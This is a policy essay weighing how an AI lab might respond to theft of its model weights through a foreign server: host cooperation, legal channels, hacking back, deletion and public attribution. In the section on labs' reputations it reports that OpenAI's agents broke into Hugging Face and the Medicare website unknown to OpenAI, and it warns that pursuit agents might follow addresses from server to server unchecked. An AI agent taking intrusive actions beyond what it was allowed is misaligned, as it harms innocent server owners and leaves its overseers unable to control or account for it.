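A willing hosting company could do most of what the lab needs within hours by copying the disk, saving the connection records and then cutting off the server. It should follow that order because a thief who suddenly loses the server may start erasing evidence elsewhere.

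Rackspace helped investigators in 2010, and Mandiant later persuaded the owners of hijacked servers to let it watch the hackers. But a weight thief may choose a hosting company that ignores complaints, and even an honest one may refuse to hand over a customer's records without a court order.

American courts can sometimes help. In 2020 Microsoft obtained a federal court order against Trickbot, a large criminal network of infected computers. The order let Microsoft disable the internet addresses of Trickbot's control servers, make their content inaccessible and block the operators from leasing more servers, according to Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute. A similar order could block the thief's access to the stolen file on that server without destroying the evidence, though a foreign host with no American business could ignore it.

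Hardly anyone would have reason to object if a lab worked with the owners of relay servers. The FBI has done the same, and a country that hosts a relay server has little to complain about if its own company agreed to help. No one is known to have protested Mandiant's arrangement, but this is weak evidence because Mandiant kept it secret.

### Going through the police

If the host refused, the lab could report the theft to the FBI. The Justice Department could then use mutual legal assistance, the formal procedure for asking another country's authorities to collect evidence. Prosecutors or a court in the transit state would order the host to hand over what was on the server.

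A formal request to another country for data often takes months. Members of the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, can ask each other to preserve the data quickly in the meantime. Taiwan is not a member, so the treaty would not have helped Google there.

The police could force an unwilling host to cooperate, and a court would be more likely to trust their evidence than a lab's. But the police would almost certainly be too late to stop the thief from making more copies.

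The US government would welcome the lab's report, as it welcomed Google's findings in 2010. In 2026, the administration planned to share intelligence about distillation with the labs. The lab might be less willing to cooperate than the government. Google argued with the FBI for months over its technical logs, and an AI lab would not want investigators reading its customers' conversations with its models.

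US officials are also willing to act openly against relays that Chinese state hackers use. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) recounts that in August 2026 the Justice Department seized the internet domains behind a scanning platform and a relay network built by a Chinese contractor, whose clients included the Ministry of State Security and the Chinese army. The group had been operating since May 2018, but Lee does not say when the FBI started investigating it, so the case does not show how long such investigations take.

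Asking the Chinese police for help would probably achieve little. When Clinton asked for a thorough and transparent review in 2010, the Chinese government responded with a denial.

### Looking inside the server

The lab could look inside the server to learn where the file went next, what tools the thieves used and whether they had robbed other companies. It probably could not learn who ordered the theft, and Google's engineers could not either.

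An American lab may soon have a legal option that Google lacked. In August 2026, President Trump ordered a programme under which approved companies can break into the computers of foreign criminal groups on the government's behalf (White House, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*, 2026). One permitted activity is a "cyber surveillance operation", which means secretly collecting information from a computer without its owner's authorisation, much as Google reportedly did in Taiwan.

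Without joining the programme, the lab could give its evidence to a participating company, which would propose an operation. One official from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security would have to approve the operation in writing. Mondaq's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Private-Sector Offensive Cyber Operations Against Transnational Criminal Organizations* (2026) quotes lawyers who describe this as "potentially" a new avenue for victims.

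It is doubtful whether the programme would cover stolen weights. The memorandum is mainly about fraud and other cybercrime. *United States President Authorizes Private Sector Cyber Operations Program* (2026), by the law firm Baker McKenzie, lists economic espionage as an example of such crime, but the memorandum itself does not mention it.

The programme also excludes groups that are part of a foreign government or "wholly operated" under its direction. Shah and Harding, in CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, take this to exclude all state-associated groups. But the wording is narrower, and officials are told to assume that a group is independent unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. A contractor that worked for a Chinese ministry but also stole for its own profit might therefore be a permitted target. A lab that wanted to use the programme would have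 a reason not to accuse the Chinese state, since a true accusation could rule the operation out.

Approval could also come too late. Shah and Harding warn that distinguishing state hackers from criminals could take months. Nick Leiserson, a panellist in IST's *Inside the Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), doubted that the programme could both move quickly and keep companies from disrupting the government's own operations. Officials had until 11 October 2026 to write the operating procedures, and no public version is known.

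Approval would not protect anyone from the transit state's law. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told the same panel that participating companies were "buying a lot of risk without much protection". An innocent third party whose system was disrupted could still sue the company in the United States, according to Crowell & Moring's *License to Hack*.

A lab that entered the server without approval would probably still avoid prosecution, as Google did. But now that the programme exists, the lab would find it harder to argue that it had no lawful alternative. In June 2026 Trump also ordered the Attorney General to prioritise cases against anyone who uses AI to access a computer illegally. The passage of the order quoted in Mondaq's *AI Authentication Management* appears under a heading about criminals but makes no exception for victims. A lab's security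 team would very likely use the lab's own models, which would bring the case within the order.

The state accused of the theft would probably say nothing about the lab's entry into the server the thieves used, as China did in 2010, because a complaint would invite questions about what the lab had found. China would have less reason to stay silent if the server belonged to a Chinese company or was in mainland China.

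In the two closest precedents, the transit states' governments reacted differently. Taiwan's government seems to have said nothing in 2010, while Australia's prime minister was furious in 2026. One reason may be that the Australian government owned the computer, so a lab should expect more anger if the server turns out to belong to a public body.

Taiwan may also be unusually restrained. In July 2026 hackers used AI agents to break into Taiwanese government systems, compromising at least 85 accounts and taking more than 2,500 personnel records. According to Lee, Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed an intrusion by AI agents but did not name a source. The ministry may not have known the source, but Taiwan's silence in 2010 is still a poor guide to how another country would behave.

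There is little evidence about how customers or other labs would react. Companies that the lab warned would have reason to be grateful. But Google and Microsoft opposed Georgia's bill to permit some hack-backs, so other technology companies might not want to defend hacking back in public.

### Deleting the file

Deleting the stolen file would help only if the lab reached the server before the thief had copied the file elsewhere. The lab could have time to do this if the server had a slow connection. At 100 megabits per second, a tenth of the speed in the example, one transfer would take about 44 hours. But the lab would have to be sure that no transfer had finished, and a careful thief would have erased the records that could show whether one had.

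Deleting the file could also destroy evidence, and would probably alert the thief. A cooperative host could disconnect the server instead, which would stop further copying at least as well and keep the evidence.

Aspen Digital classes a program that wipes stolen data from a thief's computer as "likely impermissible" without government authorisation. It is likely to be legal to encrypt data automatically as an intruder removes it, because the encryption happens on the victim's own system. A lab could try this with its weights, but only if it had set this up before the theft.

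Deletion is also riskier for bystanders. A rented server is often one of several virtual machines on the same physical computer, and Raghavan and colleagues warn that an attack on one may affect the customers who rent the others.

Google reportedly destroyed nothing in Taiwan, so the 2010 case provides no direct evidence of how governments would react if a lab deleted files. But Albanese was angry about the Medicare intrusion even though OpenAI's agent had deleted nothing, and he would presumably have been angrier if it had. Deleting files would also give the server's owner actual damage to complain about, and it carries heavier penalties under US law.

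### Accusing a state in public

A public accusation cannot recover the weights. It can warn other labs and put pressure on the US government to punish those responsible.

The US government would very probably support the lab. It backed Google in 2010 and the labs in 2026, although it was more cautious about blaming the Chinese state than about blaming companies. It could also impose penalties. The Just Security essay proposes increasingly severe measures against companies that distil American models, including the Entity List and new sanctions. The case for such measures would be stronger if someone had stolen the actual weights.

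The lab could leave the public accusation to the government. According to Lawfare, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba, in a letter to US lawmakers, of using more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June 2026. Three US agencies named Alibaba that September.

Beijing would almost certainly deny the charge and criticise Washington, as it did in 2010 and, much faster, over distillation. It could not defend weight theft as normal industry practice, so it would probably demand evidence. The lab would then have to choose between publishing its evidence and protecting its methods. If it had entered the server without permission, publishing might also mean admitting a crime.

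The transit state would probably say little, as Taiwan did in 2010.

Other labs would probably be sympathetic, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all complained of distillation in the same month. Most Aurora victims kept quiet, but they had more business in China to lose than these labs do. Customers would want to know whether the thieves had taken their data too. Google could reassure its business customers on the day of its announcement, and a lab that could not do the same might lose some of its own.

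### How the lab's position would differ from Google's

Like Google in 2010, the lab could use its own logs to trace the intrusion to a foreign server, but not to identify the thief. It would also have private evidence that outsiders could not check, and a home government already suspicious of China.

The lab would have a stronger motive than Google had to interfere with the server. After thieves reportedly took the code for Google's sign-on system, Google could look for weaknesses in it and fix them before anyone used them. A lab has no such fix for a stolen model, because the thief's copy will keep working whatever the lab changes. Google's reported restraint in Taiwan is therefore weak evidence that a lab's engineers would look at the server without interfering with it.

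Beijing would have less commercial leverage over many labs than it had over Google in 2010, when it could threaten the company's licence to operate in China. Several American labs now restrict access from China and sell little or nothing there, so they could accuse Beijing without losing much revenue.

An AI lab with no Chinese customers would still have other things to lose, since it may have employees with family in China or suppliers that depend on Chinese parts. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime* leaves open how the US programme would protect companies from diplomatic, sanctions, travel, trade or cyber consequences. Google is now an AI lab too, and its wider business gives it more to lose than a company that sells only access to models.

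Other governments would also be more likely to mistake a lab's private decision for an American operation. The NSA, CISA and the FBI described distillation as a threat to US technological leadership, so Washington already treats the labs' models as a national asset. Chinese newspapers accused Google of serving the White House, and a lab that entered a server on its own initiative in 2026 would find that charge harder to refute, because the US government now has a programme for hiring companies to do this in secret.

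*Why Cyber Privateering Threatens Geopolitical Stability*, an opinion article in Fair Observer, presents the programme as part of a growing contest between the United States and China. It notes that China revised its law on mobilising civilians and civilian resources for defence 16 days after Trump's memorandum. The timing is weak evidence that China was reacting to the memorandum, since governments usually spend much longer than 16 days preparing such a law. But each country could plausibly use the other's policy to justify its own.

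AI labs' reputations also differ from Google's in 2010. Google could present itself as a victim whose engineers had reportedly been careful. OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face and the Medicare website, and OpenAI did not know about either intrusion when it happened. If OpenAI said it had entered a server deliberately and only looked, the server's owner would have good reason to ask how OpenAI could be sure. Other labs might face the same suspicion.

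Using agents for the pursuit would also make mistakes more likely. An agent that found an address on the first server might follow it to a second and then a third before anyone had checked who owned them. Google's engineers could also have followed an address without checking who owned the server, but they would have moved more slowly.

### The case for pursuit

The most obvious advantage of entering the server is speed. A lab's engineers could look inside within hours, while a foreign court might need months. But the engineers would usually be too late to contain the theft, because the thieves could already have copied the file. Since a cooperative host could act just as quickly, speed is only a good argument for entering the server when the host is unreachable, unwilling or working with the thieves.

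Evidence can disappear while a lab waits for a formal request to go through. Aurora's known control servers went offline within about three weeks of Google noticing the intrusion, so an investigator who waited might have found nothing. But evidence that a lab collects alone is easier to dispute. The accused could say that the lab had altered the server or planted the weights on it, and no neutral witness could contradict them. A copy made by the server's host would be more convincing.

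The best argument from Aurora for pursuing thieves abroad is that a victim's investigation can help other victims. Google warned more than 30 companies, possibly because of what it saw on a server in Taiwan. If the same thieves had robbed several AI labs, what one lab found on the thieves' server could let the others close the same security gap.

Schmidle wrote, in a passage quoted by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that legal hack-backs might help individual victims but were unlikely to make the internet safer. Google's entry into the server is a partial counterexample, since it may have made other companies safer. But Schmidle was writing about a general right to hack back, which many less careful companies would use. A lab might also find no other victims to warn, because the thief might have rented the server for one stolen model.

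### The case against pursuit

The owner of a server used in the theft may be innocent. Most of the Taiwanese addresses reportedly used in Aurora belonged to an entertainment company, and hackers also route their traffic through hijacked home routers. A lab that entered such a machine could see the private files of someone who had nothing to do with the theft.

Defenders of pursuit can reply, as Baker did, that the thief has already done worse. A brief look may also let the lab warn the owner. This is a reasonable defence of looking, but it does little to justify deleting anything. It also suggests that the lab should contact the owner first, unless the owner might be working with the thief.

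The lab may also blame the wrong people. Nick Carr of Microsoft said that in cybercrime investigations, "people are regularly and willingly wrong on pretty important incidents", according to eSecurity Planet's *President Trump Signs Memo Expanding Private Sector Role in Offensive Cyber Operations*. Jason Kikta, another member of the IST panel, called it "farcical" to think that private companies could identify attackers better than the NSA.

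The risk of a false accusation is a stronger reason to delay the announcement than to stay out of the server. To look inside the server, the lab needs to know only that the file went there, which it may be able to tell from its own logs. It needs much better evidence to accuse a government, and it might find some of that evidence on the server.

Finally, the thieves might retaliate. When the FBI and its partners disrupted the Chinese hacking operation Flax Typhoon, hackers in China flooded them with traffic. The hackers gave up only when they realised they were attacking the FBI. Raghavan and colleagues point out that a private company would not have that protection. Senator Ron Wyden has also warned that more hacking by the US government "is going to invite retaliation", according to IBTimes UK's *Hack Back*.

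Nobody is publicly known to have retaliated for Google's entry, and hackers who have stolen a lab's weights are already willing to attack it. But Google acted once, reportedly changed nothing and did not publicise the entry. A lab that deleted files, or let its agents chase the thieves from one server to the next, would give them more reason to respond. The lab might also draw in the US government, which would have to decide whether to defend an operation it had not approved.
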